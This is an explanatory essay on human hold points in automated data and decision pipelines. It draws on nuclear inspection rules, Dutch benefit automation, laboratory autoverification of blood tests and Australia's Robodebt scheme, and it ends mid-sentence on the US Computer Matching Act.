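# Human hold points in automated data and decision pipelines

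## What a hold point is and what it is meant to restore

A hold point is a place in a process where work stops until an authorised person lets it continue. The term comes from engineering and construction, where later work often hides earlier work. For example, nobody can check the reinforcing steel in a floor once the concrete has set over it. Automated data and decision pipelines have a similar problem. A pipeline is a chain of automated steps that runs from raw data to a decision, with each step's output used as the next step's input. By the end, a questionable judgement about what some record meant can be hard to find. A hold point gives a person the chance to check the work, and the power to act on what they find, before the next step hides it.

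The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee inspection* rule, 10 CFR 72.160, which covers the storage of spent nuclear fuel, describes mandatory inspection hold points "beyond which work should not proceed without the consent" of a designated representative. The rule does not require a hold at every step, but a company that needs one has to mark it in the appropriate documents. Inspectors must be people other than those who did the work. Where nobody can inspect the product directly, the company has to monitor the methods, equipment and staff that produced it. An agency that buys software whose code it cannot inspect is in roughly the same position. The use of separate inspectors has a long history. *Quality Assurance and Quality Control in Nuclear Facilities and Activities*, a 2020 handbook from the International Atomic Energy Agency, traces formal quality assurance mainly to the surge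 in military production during the Second World War, and describes how makers of high-risk products came to rely on several independent confirmations of every aspect of the work.

Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, a builder's quality manual, distinguishes hold points from witness points, which are weaker. Both give an assigned party the chance to inspect, but if that party doesn't respond, work stays stopped at a hold point and can continue at a witness point. By this test, much of what organisations call human oversight of software, such as a dashboard or a weekly sample of decisions sent to someone's inbox, looks like a witness point. The manual also recommends adding a hold whenever a quality check finds a defect and keeping it until the repairs are complete, so a hold need not be in the original plan.

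A pause is a hold point only if it waits for a release, the recorded act by which a person lets a held item proceed, changed or unchanged. For example, a built-in hold in a rocket countdown may end at a fixed time, when crews finish a checklist, or when mission managers give a "go". Only the pause that waits for the managers is a hold point, and their "go" is the release.

### One claim through five stages

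There is no standard way to divide a pipeline into stages. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) make this point about machine learning in *Safeguarding Autonomy* and use four phases. For systems that end in decisions about individual people, five stages are convenient: collection, aggregation (combining records from different sources), modelling, analysis and decision output.

In an invented example, a mother applies for a child supplement for households earning less than €1,800 a month. She earns €1,400 a month, so she is entitled to it. But the tax office has her income on record from last year, when she also had a second job and earned €24,000, or €2,000 a month.

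| Stage | What the joined system does with the claim | What an official could have chosen to do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Takes €1,400 from a form with one box for monthly income | Ask whether the income is steady, and write down that she lost a job |
| Aggregation | Attaches last year's tax record and converts it to €2,000 a month | Work out which figure describes the household now |
| Modelling | Scores the claim with a model fitted to past claims, where gaps of this size often went with false declarations | Doubt that the past claims resemble this one |
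| Analysis | Classes the €600 gap and the high score as undeclared income | Look for another explanation |
| Decision output | Refuses the supplement, prints the letter and sends the result to other agencies | Wait, pay provisionally, or make an exception |

Every step worked as its designers intended, and the answer was still wrong. A mismatch of dates at aggregation looked like suspicious behaviour at modelling, and by the time the letter went out it had become an official fact about her. When separate offices handled these stages, the file sat on a desk between them, and whoever picked it up could send it back. An agency that joins the stages without a break removes these pauses and the choices people made during them, usually without anyone explicitly deciding that those choices should go.

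*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how data and decisions pass between organisations in the Dutch child benefit system, which had just under two million claimants in 2014. When a municipality registers a birth, the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, whose system prepares an application for the parents to check. The computer settled 77% of cases that year. Officials handled the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the case had foreign aspects and the database lacked the data. Notice of the decision then goes to a separate body that pays a means-tested supplement, and that body's computers start preparing an application for it.

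Judging by this account, a hold should go before data crosses to another agency, because stopping bad data there is a good deal easier than correcting it afterwards. Agencies mostly did not check the substance of the data they received from each other. They expected citizens to report errors, though the correction procedure did not always work well. Undoing a decision could also be technically awkward. Where the system had stored a decision as a two-digit code, staff who later retracted it could not delete the code, only attach a note that it was wrong.

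The software sent 23% of child benefit cases to officials, which was a kind of hold. The share of items that a system sends to a person is called the referral rate. Officials saw only the cases the software sent them, so a claim like the mother's, where the data was complete and the software gave a wrong answer with high confidence, might never have reached anyone.

### Discretion, and where it goes

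The official at each desk had discretion, meaning the authority and practical ability to choose among outcomes in an individual case. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, surveyed how law and other disciplines use the word and found that the concept has many sides. Both authority and ability matter for hold points, since an official can keep the formal authority long after losing the practical ability.

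In 1980, the political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of front-line discretion. He called public employees "street-level bureaucrats" if they deal directly with citizens and have substantial freedom in handing out benefits or penalties, such as welfare workers, tax inspectors and police officers. No rulebook covers every case, so they have to decide what the rules mean for the person in front of them. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

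*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to officials' freedom to use their own judgement in two Dutch agencies. In the student grants office, officials once estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s to store data and print decisions, but automating one step forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it. Printing decisions from templates required fixed categories of decision. Those categories required a standard assessment, which determined in advance which facts the office would collect. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff mostly typed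 in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Later, students began entering the data themselves.

Bovens and Zouridis call these arrangements street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy, with full, partial and no human involvement in individual cases. For anyone designing a hold, the most useful part of their account is how standardisation spreads back to earlier steps. If the only hold comes at the end of the mother's claim, an official may have full legal power but lack the information needed to use it, because the form had no box for a lost job.

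In a system-level bureaucracy, the designers who turn a law into code still exercise discretion. An administrative court later rejected the interpretation of the students' travel-expenses rules that designers had built into the grant system's algorithm. When a designer misreads a rule, the system gets every case wrong in the same way, not just the cases one caseworker would have handled. Bovens and Zouridis also see a new kind of arbitrariness in the rigidity of such systems. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a traffic fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this under the automated system introduced in 1990.

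Officials who decided cases themselves were not always fair. The grants officials gave girls less money because girls could sew their own clothes, and the head of the department turned against one student after seeing him arrive by car. Software would not have seen him arrive. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors came where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. This finding is awkward for hold points, which also combine software with human judgment, and it makes evidence on how reviewers behave important to the case for them.

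Bovens and Zouridis suggest two remedies for rigidity: hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from the rule where the result would be plainly unjust, and a guarantee that a staff member will assess an individual situation on request. Both depend largely on the citizen noticing that something has gone wrong and saying so. A hold point can catch the case earlier, without requiring the citizen to understand how the agency calculated their income.

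Another argument is that automation never removes discretion in the first place. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) starts from the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned industrial monopoly, where rules covered nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they could decide how and when to do it, which gave them a great deal of power in the factory. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that algorithms work like Crozier's rules. They fix in advance how each case is treated, without reconsideration at the moment of decision, so discretion is concentrated wherever people are uncertain about how the algorithm operates or what to do with its output.

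They illustrate this with other researchers' fieldwork. Judges in US criminal courts ignored or openly criticised risk scores, and could because courts had no tradition of treating such scores as evidence. In Los Angeles, where an algorithm ranked homeless people for housing, power moved to the workers who filled in the survey, because agencies differed over how to record the answers. On crowdwork platforms, where software accepts or rejects small paid tasks, workers traded advice through unofficial channels about which answers would pass.

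This evidence is suggestive at best, since the essay uses three cases chosen to illustrate a theory. But the housing case in particular seems right, and it changes what a hold point is for. If some discretion survives in any pipeline, an agency can either leave it with whoever is typing, unseen and unaccountable, or assign it to a responsible person at a known point. Pääkkönen and colleagues lean towards the second option when they propose that designers "cultivate" relevant uncertainties instead of trying to eliminate them all. They also ask whether institutions need clear approval procedures for overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the system's output. They offer these ideas as directions for research, not as tested recommendations.

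Following Crozier, they distinguish uncertainty from risk, which can be assigned a probability. A model's 60% confidence score is a measure of risk. But the model doesn't take into account that the mother lost her job, and its confidence may be 95% without that fact. An agency that holds only low-confidence cases will miss claims like hers.

### Showing a boundary and stopping at it

Interface designers use the word "seam" for a boundary between steps or systems where people can see, question and stop what passes across. Mark Weiser, the computer scientist who pioneered ubiquitous computing (computers spread through everyday surroundings), argued in the 1990s against making every tool and place feel the same, and called for systems with "beautiful seams". Chalmers and MacColl took up his argument in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* and questioned whether designers should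 treat seamless integration as a requirement. They pointed out that sensors are uncertain and representations ambiguous, and that users notice such seams and put them to their own uses.

*Undoing Seamlessness* (Hengesbach, 2022) quotes a summary by Sarah Inman and David Ribes, in which seamless design aims at clarity, simplicity and consistency, while seamful design favours configurability and the "revelation of complexity, ambiguity, or inconsistency". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Inman and Ribes reject treating the two as rivals, because no system reveals everything and the practical question is which boundaries to open. It takes a condition for opening one from Chalmers and Galani. The user should be able to reveal a seam when the task is to understand or change the mechanism underneath, and should see it in a form that is robust, simple and easy to manipulate.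 Researchers have since applied seamful design to AI systems.

Most of this work is about making seams visible. Hengesbach applies it to data visualisation, where a designer might disclose the sources of the data, the transformations behind a chart or the uncertainty in it. That helps a reader who has time to think, but it can be useless in a pipeline. Suppose the agency's software labels the €2,000 figure "from last year's tax return", but the payment run starts at midnight whether or not anyone has read the label. The mother still gets nothing, even though the seam is visible.

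A hold point has to stop the process and show the reviewer enough to make a decision. An official who opens a case and finds only a red flag, a score and two buttons can halt the claim but has no basis for deciding whether to. Neither tradition asks for both, because the nuclear rule assumes the inspector can look at the weld, and the seamful designers mostly assume the user is free to wait.

### The parts of a hold point

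Suppose the agency puts a hold between aggregation and modelling, when the tax record is joined to the claim. The agency has to settle seven things, and omitting any one makes the hold fail in a different way.

A hold point needs a trigger, the rule that determines which items stop. For example, the trigger could stop any claim where declared income and the tax record differ by more than €300 a month. Without a trigger, staff must either examine every claim or rely on someone happening to notice a strange one.

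The stop itself has to block every route out. If the claim waits in a queue while a copy of the €2,000 figure goes to the housing agency, the official's screen may show "pending", but the damage has already started at the agency.

The evidence for an income mismatch is the two income figures, the period each covers, and the source of each. An official who sees only the label "income mismatch" can't tell whether the person lost a job or lied about their income, and will tend to accept the system's conclusion.

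One specific person must have the authority to release the claim and, following the nuclear rule, should not be the person who produced the work under inspection. When a whole department shares a queue, no one tends to take responsibility for it. The person releasing the claim must also have the legal power to act. A better screen for the Dutch prosecutor would not have helped the driver with the missing road sign, because the prosecutor no longer had any power to reduce the fine.

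The responses a reviewer is allowed to give usually get too little thought. For the mother's claim, the useful responses are correcting the income figure, asking her about it, or sending the claim back to collection for more facts. If the software offers only "accept" and "reject", the agency has recreated the problem with the grant official's button, and a conscientious reviewer has to choose between two wrong answers.

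A timeout default determines what happens to a held item if nobody acts in time. If the default is to proceed on the system's figure, the hold point becomes a witness point whenever staff fall behind, probably without anyone announcing it. If the default is to keep waiting, nobody processes a wrong figure, but a family may go without money. The agency could also pay provisionally and correct the amount later, but it might then have debts to recover. If the agency doesn't choose a default, the default will be whatever its scheduling software does with unfinished jobs.

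Finally, the agency needs a record of who released the claim, when, on what evidence and with what changes. Without it, an auditor can't distinguish a considered release from one clicked through without thought. The record would also help the designers, who would know to fix the aggregation step if a few hundred corrections all read "lost a job since last tax year".

### Different degrees of automation at different stages

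A hold point assumes that one pipeline can be heavily automated in some places and lightly in others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four functions that can each range separately from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Engineers had long described automation on a single scale, from full manual control to a machine acting alone, on which more human control always meant less automation overall. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes people's work rather than merely reducing it, so a designer should ask what job remains for the person.

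Their functions do not match the five pipeline stages exactly. Collection and most of aggregation fall under acquiring information, while modelling and analysis fall under analysing it. Decision output covers two functions, choosing to refuse the mother's claim and sending the letter, and a hold can be placed between them. The agency could also leave the arithmetic, the letter and the payment fully automatic and ask a person only which income figure to use, which would restore the choice that matters in her case.

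A pipeline can also move up the scale without anyone intending it. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that tools built to support a decision often end up automating it. A system that presents a finished recommendation has already done the analysis without the person, who then has to make sense of the result. They contrast this with tools that lay out evidence for and against several hypotheses, or that only ask questions about the person's own reasoning. They also treat friction, meaning deliberate moments that slow a user down, as a design resource. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but the mechanism it describes is close to what happened to the Dutch grants officials, who still made the decision but no longer did the analysis.

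The four-stage model has critics among the people who study real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models based on how individuals process information may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and observation has been frustrating. That seems a fair criticism of using the model to predict whether an official will notice that the mother has lost her job. It applies less to the more modest use of going through a pipeline function by function and asking how much of each one a machine should do.

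## Holding data when it is collected

An agency can put two holds at the start of its pipeline. The first requires someone to approve the form or feed before the agency begins collecting a new kind of data. This decision comes up a few times a year, so people can make it in a meeting. The second hold stops individual records as they arrive. Because that happens thousands of times a day, software has to check most records and pass only the doubtful ones to a person.

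### Approving a new kind of data

With a hold before the benefit form goes live, a named person would have to approve the purpose of the data, the categories the form offers and what counts as a missing answer. That person might have noticed that the form gave the mother nowhere to report a lost job.

The purpose of collecting data needs separate approval because the same figure can be harmless in one context and damaging in another. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, argue that privacy rules should consider who is sharing data and why, not only what type of data it is. On that view, permission to collect income data for a benefit calculation wouldn't automatically cover using it in a fraud model. They also warn against "conceptual overfitting", or forcing a complex concept to fit data that represents it poorly in order to make a model easier to build. Using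 last year's tax record to represent what a household lives on now is a mild case.

Missing answers can look like real ones. Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026), in *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, describe "disguised missing values", such as "Unknown" in a street field or 1 January 1900 as a date of birth. A compulsory field with no "I don't know" option encourages people to enter them. If a claimant types 0 in the income field to get to the next page, the agency records a household with no income.

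People also make choices when they label and clean data. Labels are the answers a model learns to predict, so before the agency could train its fraud model, someone had to decide which past claims counted as false declarations. *Automating the ML Pipeline*, a textbook chapter, describes asking several people to label the same item and accepting the label only when they agree. Disagreement can therefore trigger a hold with little extra work. The chapter also warns that when software proposes labels for people to confirm, a carelessly designed interface leads them to confirm everything.

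Cleaning data means removing outliers, filling gaps and converting formats. Analysts often write cleaning code for the data they have at the time. If a date later arrives in an unexpected format, the code may produce a wrong value without crashing, which makes the model less accurate. An analyst who deletes households with unusual incomes is also deciding that the model will learn nothing about them. It seems reasonable to have a second person approve rules for deleting data, and to hold a batch when a rule deletes far more records than usual.

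### How laboratories release blood tests

Hospital laboratories use a well-developed version of the second hold, called autoverification. An analyser measures a blood sample, and software checks the result against a set of rules. If the result passes every rule, it goes to the doctor without anyone in the laboratory looking at it. Otherwise, it is held for a technologist or specialist to review.

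*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the rules at a Turkish university hospital whose laboratory runs around 270,000 tests a month.

| Check | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Quality control | Results from an analyser that has failed its routine control tests |
| Instrument flag | Results where the analyser reports a fault, such as a clotted sample |
| Serum index | Results that damaged red cells or other interference may have distorted |
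| Limits | Results outside a range set for that test |
| Critical value | Results so dangerous that staff must first tell the doctor |
| Consistency | Results that cannot both be right, such as a part larger than its total |
| Delta check | Results too far from the same patient's previous one |

The rules run at the same time, and failing any one of them holds the result for the specialist, who sees which rule it failed. If someone repeats the test after a failure, the new result also goes to the specialist, whatever it is. This prevents people from avoiding the hold by rerunning the sample until the number looks right.

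Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) makes a team responsible for designing and testing the rules for automatic release of laboratory results, and the laboratory manager responsible for approving them. Staff must be able to stop automatic release at any moment, and the team should initially review the system at least once a year. Results without the patient's age and sex are always held for a person to review.

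### A delta check, worked through

A patient's results vary a little even when nothing has changed, because analysers are imprecise and bodies fluctuate. Laboratories express both kinds of variation as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. A common formula for the largest change to accept is:

limit = Z × √2 × √(CV of the analyser² + CV within a person²)

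The formula includes √2 because the check compares two results, each with its own variation. With Z set to 1.96, the difference between a stable patient's two results would exceed the limit by chance about 5% of the time.

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for a Beijing hospital. For free thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, the analyser's CV was 7.0% and the within-person CV was 7.7%. The square root of 7.0² + 7.7² is 10.4, and multiplying that by √2 and 1.96 gives a limit of 28.8%.

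Suppose a patient's last result was 1.20 nanograms per decilitre and today's is 1.60. The software holds today's result because it is 33% higher, even though it is within the hospital's accepted range of 0.80 to 1.81. A result of 1.50, a rise of 25%, would pass. At Çinpolat's hospital, where the limit for the same hormone is 16.5%, a specialist would look at both results.

The form of the rule also affects which results pass. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* compared two delta rules for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar that laboratories report as a percentage. One rule allowed a relative change of 8.5% and passed 98.8% of results. The other allowed an absolute change of 0.5 percentage points and passed 95.4%. A rise from 8.0% to 8.6% passes the relative rule but fails the absolute one.

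### How much goes out, and how much of it is wrong

Çinpolat's system released 71.1% of test results automatically, but only 21% of tubes. A tube usually serves several tests, and one failure delays part of the report. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* found a smaller gap for clotting tests: each test passed more than 91% of the time, and 78.9% of whole samples passed. The same arithmetic applies to benefit claims. If software checks 20 fields and each has an independent 2% chance of failing, it will hold about a third of claims.

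Release rates don't show whether the right results were released. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) compared a Thai hospital's existing rules with an XGBoost machine-learning model on 12,641 blood counts. A count needed review if, for example, it contained abnormal white cells or clumped platelets, or differed too much from a manual count. The two methods' rates are converted below to results per 1,000 blood counts, of which 309 needed review.

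| Method | Needed review and held | Needed review but released | Held unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's rules | 275 | 34 | 376 |
| XGBoost, set to catch 95% | 294 | 15 | 128 |
| XGBoost, set to catch 97.5% | 301 | 8 | 215 |

The model did better on both measures, at least in this one hospital and without delta checks. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, describe another AI system that automatically released 88.14% of biochemistry reports, with a false-negative rate of 0.62%. They ask laboratories to report false releases and false holds separately, which seems right, since a false release can harm a patient and a false hold mostly wastes time.

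False releases are hard to count. During a trial of the Beijing system, senior technologists rechecked 151 of the 4,540 results it had passed and found no mistakes, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%, or some 90 of the passed results.

Delta checks have a weaker record than their popularity suggests. Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed them in 1974 to find samples carrying the wrong patient's name, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. In *Delta check practices and outcomes*, Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017) followed 4,505 episodes at 49 laboratories in which results failed a delta check. Only about 5% involved a testing problem, and 12 were mislabelled samples. Many of the rest were real changes in the patient, from illness, treatment or transfusion. Staff reported 55.8% of the results without change or comment.

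Alerts are often false largely because real mix-ups are rare. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* puts the rate at roughly 1 in 1,000 samples, though it is probably higher because staff under-report mix-ups. At that rate, 100,000 samples would include 100 mix-ups. A good check that found 90 of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the other samples would produce 5,085 alerts, of which fewer than 2% would be real mix-ups.

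Reviewers may also check the wrong item. In Ford (2015), an account of the same 49-laboratory study, staff checked the current sample 36 times more often than the previous one, although the previous sample was involved in 23.8% of the testing problems. The older figure was also the one that needed checking in the mother's claim.

### Checking whole batches

Companies often retrain machine-learning models every few hours or days on the newest data. A corrupted batch then spoils both that day's predictions and the next model. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) describes a system that Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues built at Meta to find such batches before retraining.

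The simplest tests apply to one record at a time. A schema test checks that each field has the right form, such as a number in the income field. A range test checks that each value is within bounds, so a negative age would fail. Shankar and colleagues call this kind of validation necessary but not sufficient, because most pipelines have some of it and still suffer from corrupted data.

A distribution test compares the batch as a whole with earlier batches. One version that they describe takes a daily statistic and accepts today's value if it lies within:

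average of the last 7 days ± z × standard deviation of those 7 days

Suppose a new version of the benefit form enters 0 whenever an applicant leaves the income box blank. Every 0 is a valid number within range, so it passes the schema and range tests. Over the past week, the daily share of claims with zero income was 4, 5, 3, 4, 5, 4 and 3%. The average is 4% and the standard deviation is 0.76 percentage points, so with z set to 3 the accepted range is 1.7% to 6.3%. Today's share is 9%, so the batch stops.

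Suppose someone releases the batch uncorrected and it joins the seven-day history. The average rises to 4.7, the standard deviation to 1.9 and the upper limit to 10.4%. If tomorrow's batch is also at 9%, it will pass, because one careless release has made the check too loose to catch it. The history should leave out failed batches, and Meta's final method compares each new day only with earlier days that had no known failure.

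A stopped batch goes into quarantine, which is storage that later steps can't read. At Meta the old model then stays in service and goes stale if batches are blocked too often, but a check that blocks too rarely lets a broken model replace it. For the benefits agency, quarantining the whole day's claims delays payment to everyone, including the 91% whose claims don't show zero income. Holding only the claims that do is better for applicants, but anyone who calculates poverty statistics from the released claims will find no households without income. Later steps need at least a count of the missing records and the reason they are missing.

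On-call engineers at Meta receive the alerts and can block a new model, but they often look after data they didn't create. An engineer can see that the share of zeros has doubled, but perhaps only the person who runs the form knows that the form changed on Monday. Releasing held data should probably require that person's agreement.

### Software that writes the checks

Someone has to think of each rule, and researchers have recently given part of this job to language models. Glock and colleagues show a model one faulty record, ask it for rules that would catch the fault, and then filter out rules that don't run, miss the fault or duplicate others. The average F1 score, which combines errors caught with false alarms and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.66. It was only 0.4 for contradictions between fields, such as a postcode that doesn't match its city.

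The final rule sets, when limited to rules that raised no false alarms in testing, caught at least half of the faulty records on four of five datasets. On the fifth, a set of tax records, accepting six false alarms raised the share caught by about 70 percentage points, to 99.6%. This is a good argument for holding a few sound records. But the method starts from an error that has already caused trouble downstream, so it mainly prevents that error from recurring.

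Generated rules also need their own hold. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) lists a sample rule requiring one cell measurement, "normal nucleoli", to be lower than another, "mitoses", in every record. Someone who knows pathology should decide whether that constraint is real before the pipeline uses it to hold patients' data.

### What gets past

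Plausible but wrong values are the most serious gap. If a nurse draws blood too close to a drip, the fluid dilutes the sample. With 13% fluid, a haemoglobin level of 8.0 grams per decilitre reads just under 7.0, a common transfusion threshold. A delta check may well miss this 13% fall. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, calculated a haemoglobin limit that allows a fall of 18%. Together, their limits for all tests caught all 43 errors in their sample, but laboratory staff had already noticed these errors.

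Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, looked for contaminated counts that had gone unnoticed. They trained models to recognise a dip followed by a recovery, then ran them on a year of blood counts from two US institutions. The models marked 9,767 counts as contaminated, about 2% of those they could assess. All had gone into patients' records without comment, and 2,376 transfusions were potentially unnecessary. In a random sample that experts reviewed, about 81% of the models' positive findings were right, but the models found only 35% to 40% of the contaminated counts, so the true number may be higher. The method needs the patient's next blood count, so it can't yet hold a result in time.

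Frequent false alarms lead people to loosen or abandon the checks. Meta's engineers used to get an alert whenever the share of filled-in values for a feature fell by more than 30%. Too many alerts were false, so the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro say they chose their limits partly by how many staff were available to review results.

Looser limits can be an improvement, though. The Beijing laboratory found that some of its ranges were stricter than necessary, and adjusting them raised automatic release from 75.2% to 77.8%. *Combined strategy of knowledge-based rule selection and historical data percentile-based range determination* reports increases of 19% to 51% across 20 laboratories after the rules were redesigned. A laboratory can tell whether a looser limit is better only if it also counts the wrong results it releases.

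A missing record can't trigger a hold. Delta checks compare a result with the patient's previous one, so they don't work for new patients. At Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro's hospital, only 46% to 63% of results, depending on the test, had a previous result to compare with. Similarly, if a family gives up halfway through a benefit form, there is no claim to hold. To notice missing records, an agency needs to know from another source what should have arrived. *Automating the ML Pipeline* recommends watching outside data feeds for gaps, and the Dutch Social Insurance Bank could similarly query a large municipality that reports no births for a week. For a means-tested supplement, the agency would first have to estimate how many eligible families never applied.

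## Holding data when records are combined

Aggregation means either linking records about the same person from different sources or replacing many values with a total or an average. Both lose context. Linking brings over a figure without much of the information needed to interpret it, such as the period it covered or how the source defined income. A total doesn't show how the amounts were spread over time. Thirteen fortnights at A$2,000 and twenty-six at A$1,000 both come to A$26,000, and someone who has only the total can't tell which happened.

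Software has trouble catching this kind of mistake because every number can be correct, and A$26,000 would pass the usual tests for incoming data. A reviewer has to check whether the combined figure still fits the question, which usually means looking at the original records before a later step discards them or acts on the total.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services removed a hold of this kind when it introduced Robodebt, its 2015–2019 scheme to recover overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful type of public inquiry, investigated the scheme, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of its report.

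The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Recipients declared their earnings each fortnight, while employers gave the tax office one figure for a longer period, often the whole financial year. A discrepancy between the two was a reason to investigate. Each year staff picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to give more specific payment information. The department might claim a debt only after this process.

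Robodebt's designers wanted to do without the officer wherever possible. The system sent recipients a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the software raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of cases its officers used to review in a year.

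Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She spends the other half on benefits and truthfully declares no earnings.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 in total |
| What averaging shows per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 in total |
| What she declared per fortnight | Not on benefits | A$0 | A$0 in total |
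| What she apparently failed to declare | Nothing | A$1,000 per fortnight | A$13,000 in total |

Her debt would be the supposed overpayment. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule, to keep the arithmetic simple), a fortnightly income of A$1,000 reduces it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the debt would come to A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, although she actually owes nothing.

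Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. Cases like hers were common. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed official data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results for Austaxpolicy. He found that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income through the year, compared with around 5% on Newstart, the main unemployment payment, and 5% to 10% on parenting payments. More than 80% of people with variable incomes had periods when they were over A$200 a fortnight away from their average. Averaging therefore gave the wrong fortnightly income for nearly everyone with earnings, although not every wrong figure produced a debt. Michigan's unemployment fraud system also spread earnings evenly over time.

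The letter paused the process, but it worked more like a witness point than a hold point. If the recipient didn't respond in time, the department proceeded by default with the averaged figure. It had good reason to expect silence, because only about 40% of people made contact during the 2015 pilots. Some letters went to addresses that were years out of date. The department also deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. It asked for proof of earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

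Some people who replied also had their income averaged. They logged on, saw that the annual figure was right and confirmed it, and the system then averaged it without having warned them. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The software also sometimes counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, an error that an officer reading the file might well have noticed.

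Better review of individual cases would not have made the scheme lawful. Australian social security law bases entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. This needed to be settled before the matching began, when Cabinet had to approve the scheme. But a hold gives little protection when the people asking for release control the evidence. The proposal that ministers received in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one official engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading colleagues while they prepared that proposal. A second did so in 2017 by misleading the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Commission cleared the four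 other people it investigated.

The department improved the scheme before it ended. Manthorpe (2019), in *Submission by the Commonwealth Ombudsman*, reported that a newer version filtered cases better before sending letters and tried harder to reach people. It raised fewer debts, and the department later had to reduce a smaller proportion of them. This is modest evidence that checking earlier helps. However, the newer version could still use tax office data if people didn't respond. Manthorpe's office had also concluded in 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law.

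In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports a further sum of about A$112 million in compensation paid in 2022 and another A$475 million that a court approved in June 2026. The budget package containing Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Robodebt didn't save much labour either, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

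The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended legal advice on the whole exchange of data between the two agencies, proper documentation of every step in a matching programme, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that staff consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt. None of its 57 recommendations explicitly requires an official to confirm a match before the agency raises a debt, a surprising gap given how the old process worked.

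### Verifying a match before acting on it

The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 applies mainly when agencies compare computerised records to decide who qualifies for a federal benefit or to recover benefit payments. It requires one hold before a matching programme starts and another before an agency acts against an individual.

Agencies must sign a written agreement before they start a programme. It sets out the purpose and legal authority, the records they will compare, the savings they expect, how they will verify results and when they will destroy the data. Each agency's Data Integrity Board, made up of senior officials, must then approve it. The agreement lasts at most 18 months, and the board can extend it by up to a year if nothing has changed. The expiry date is useful because someone has to review the programme even if nobody complains.

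If a match suggests that a person isn't entitled to a benefit, the agency can't refuse, reduce or stop it until three things have happened:

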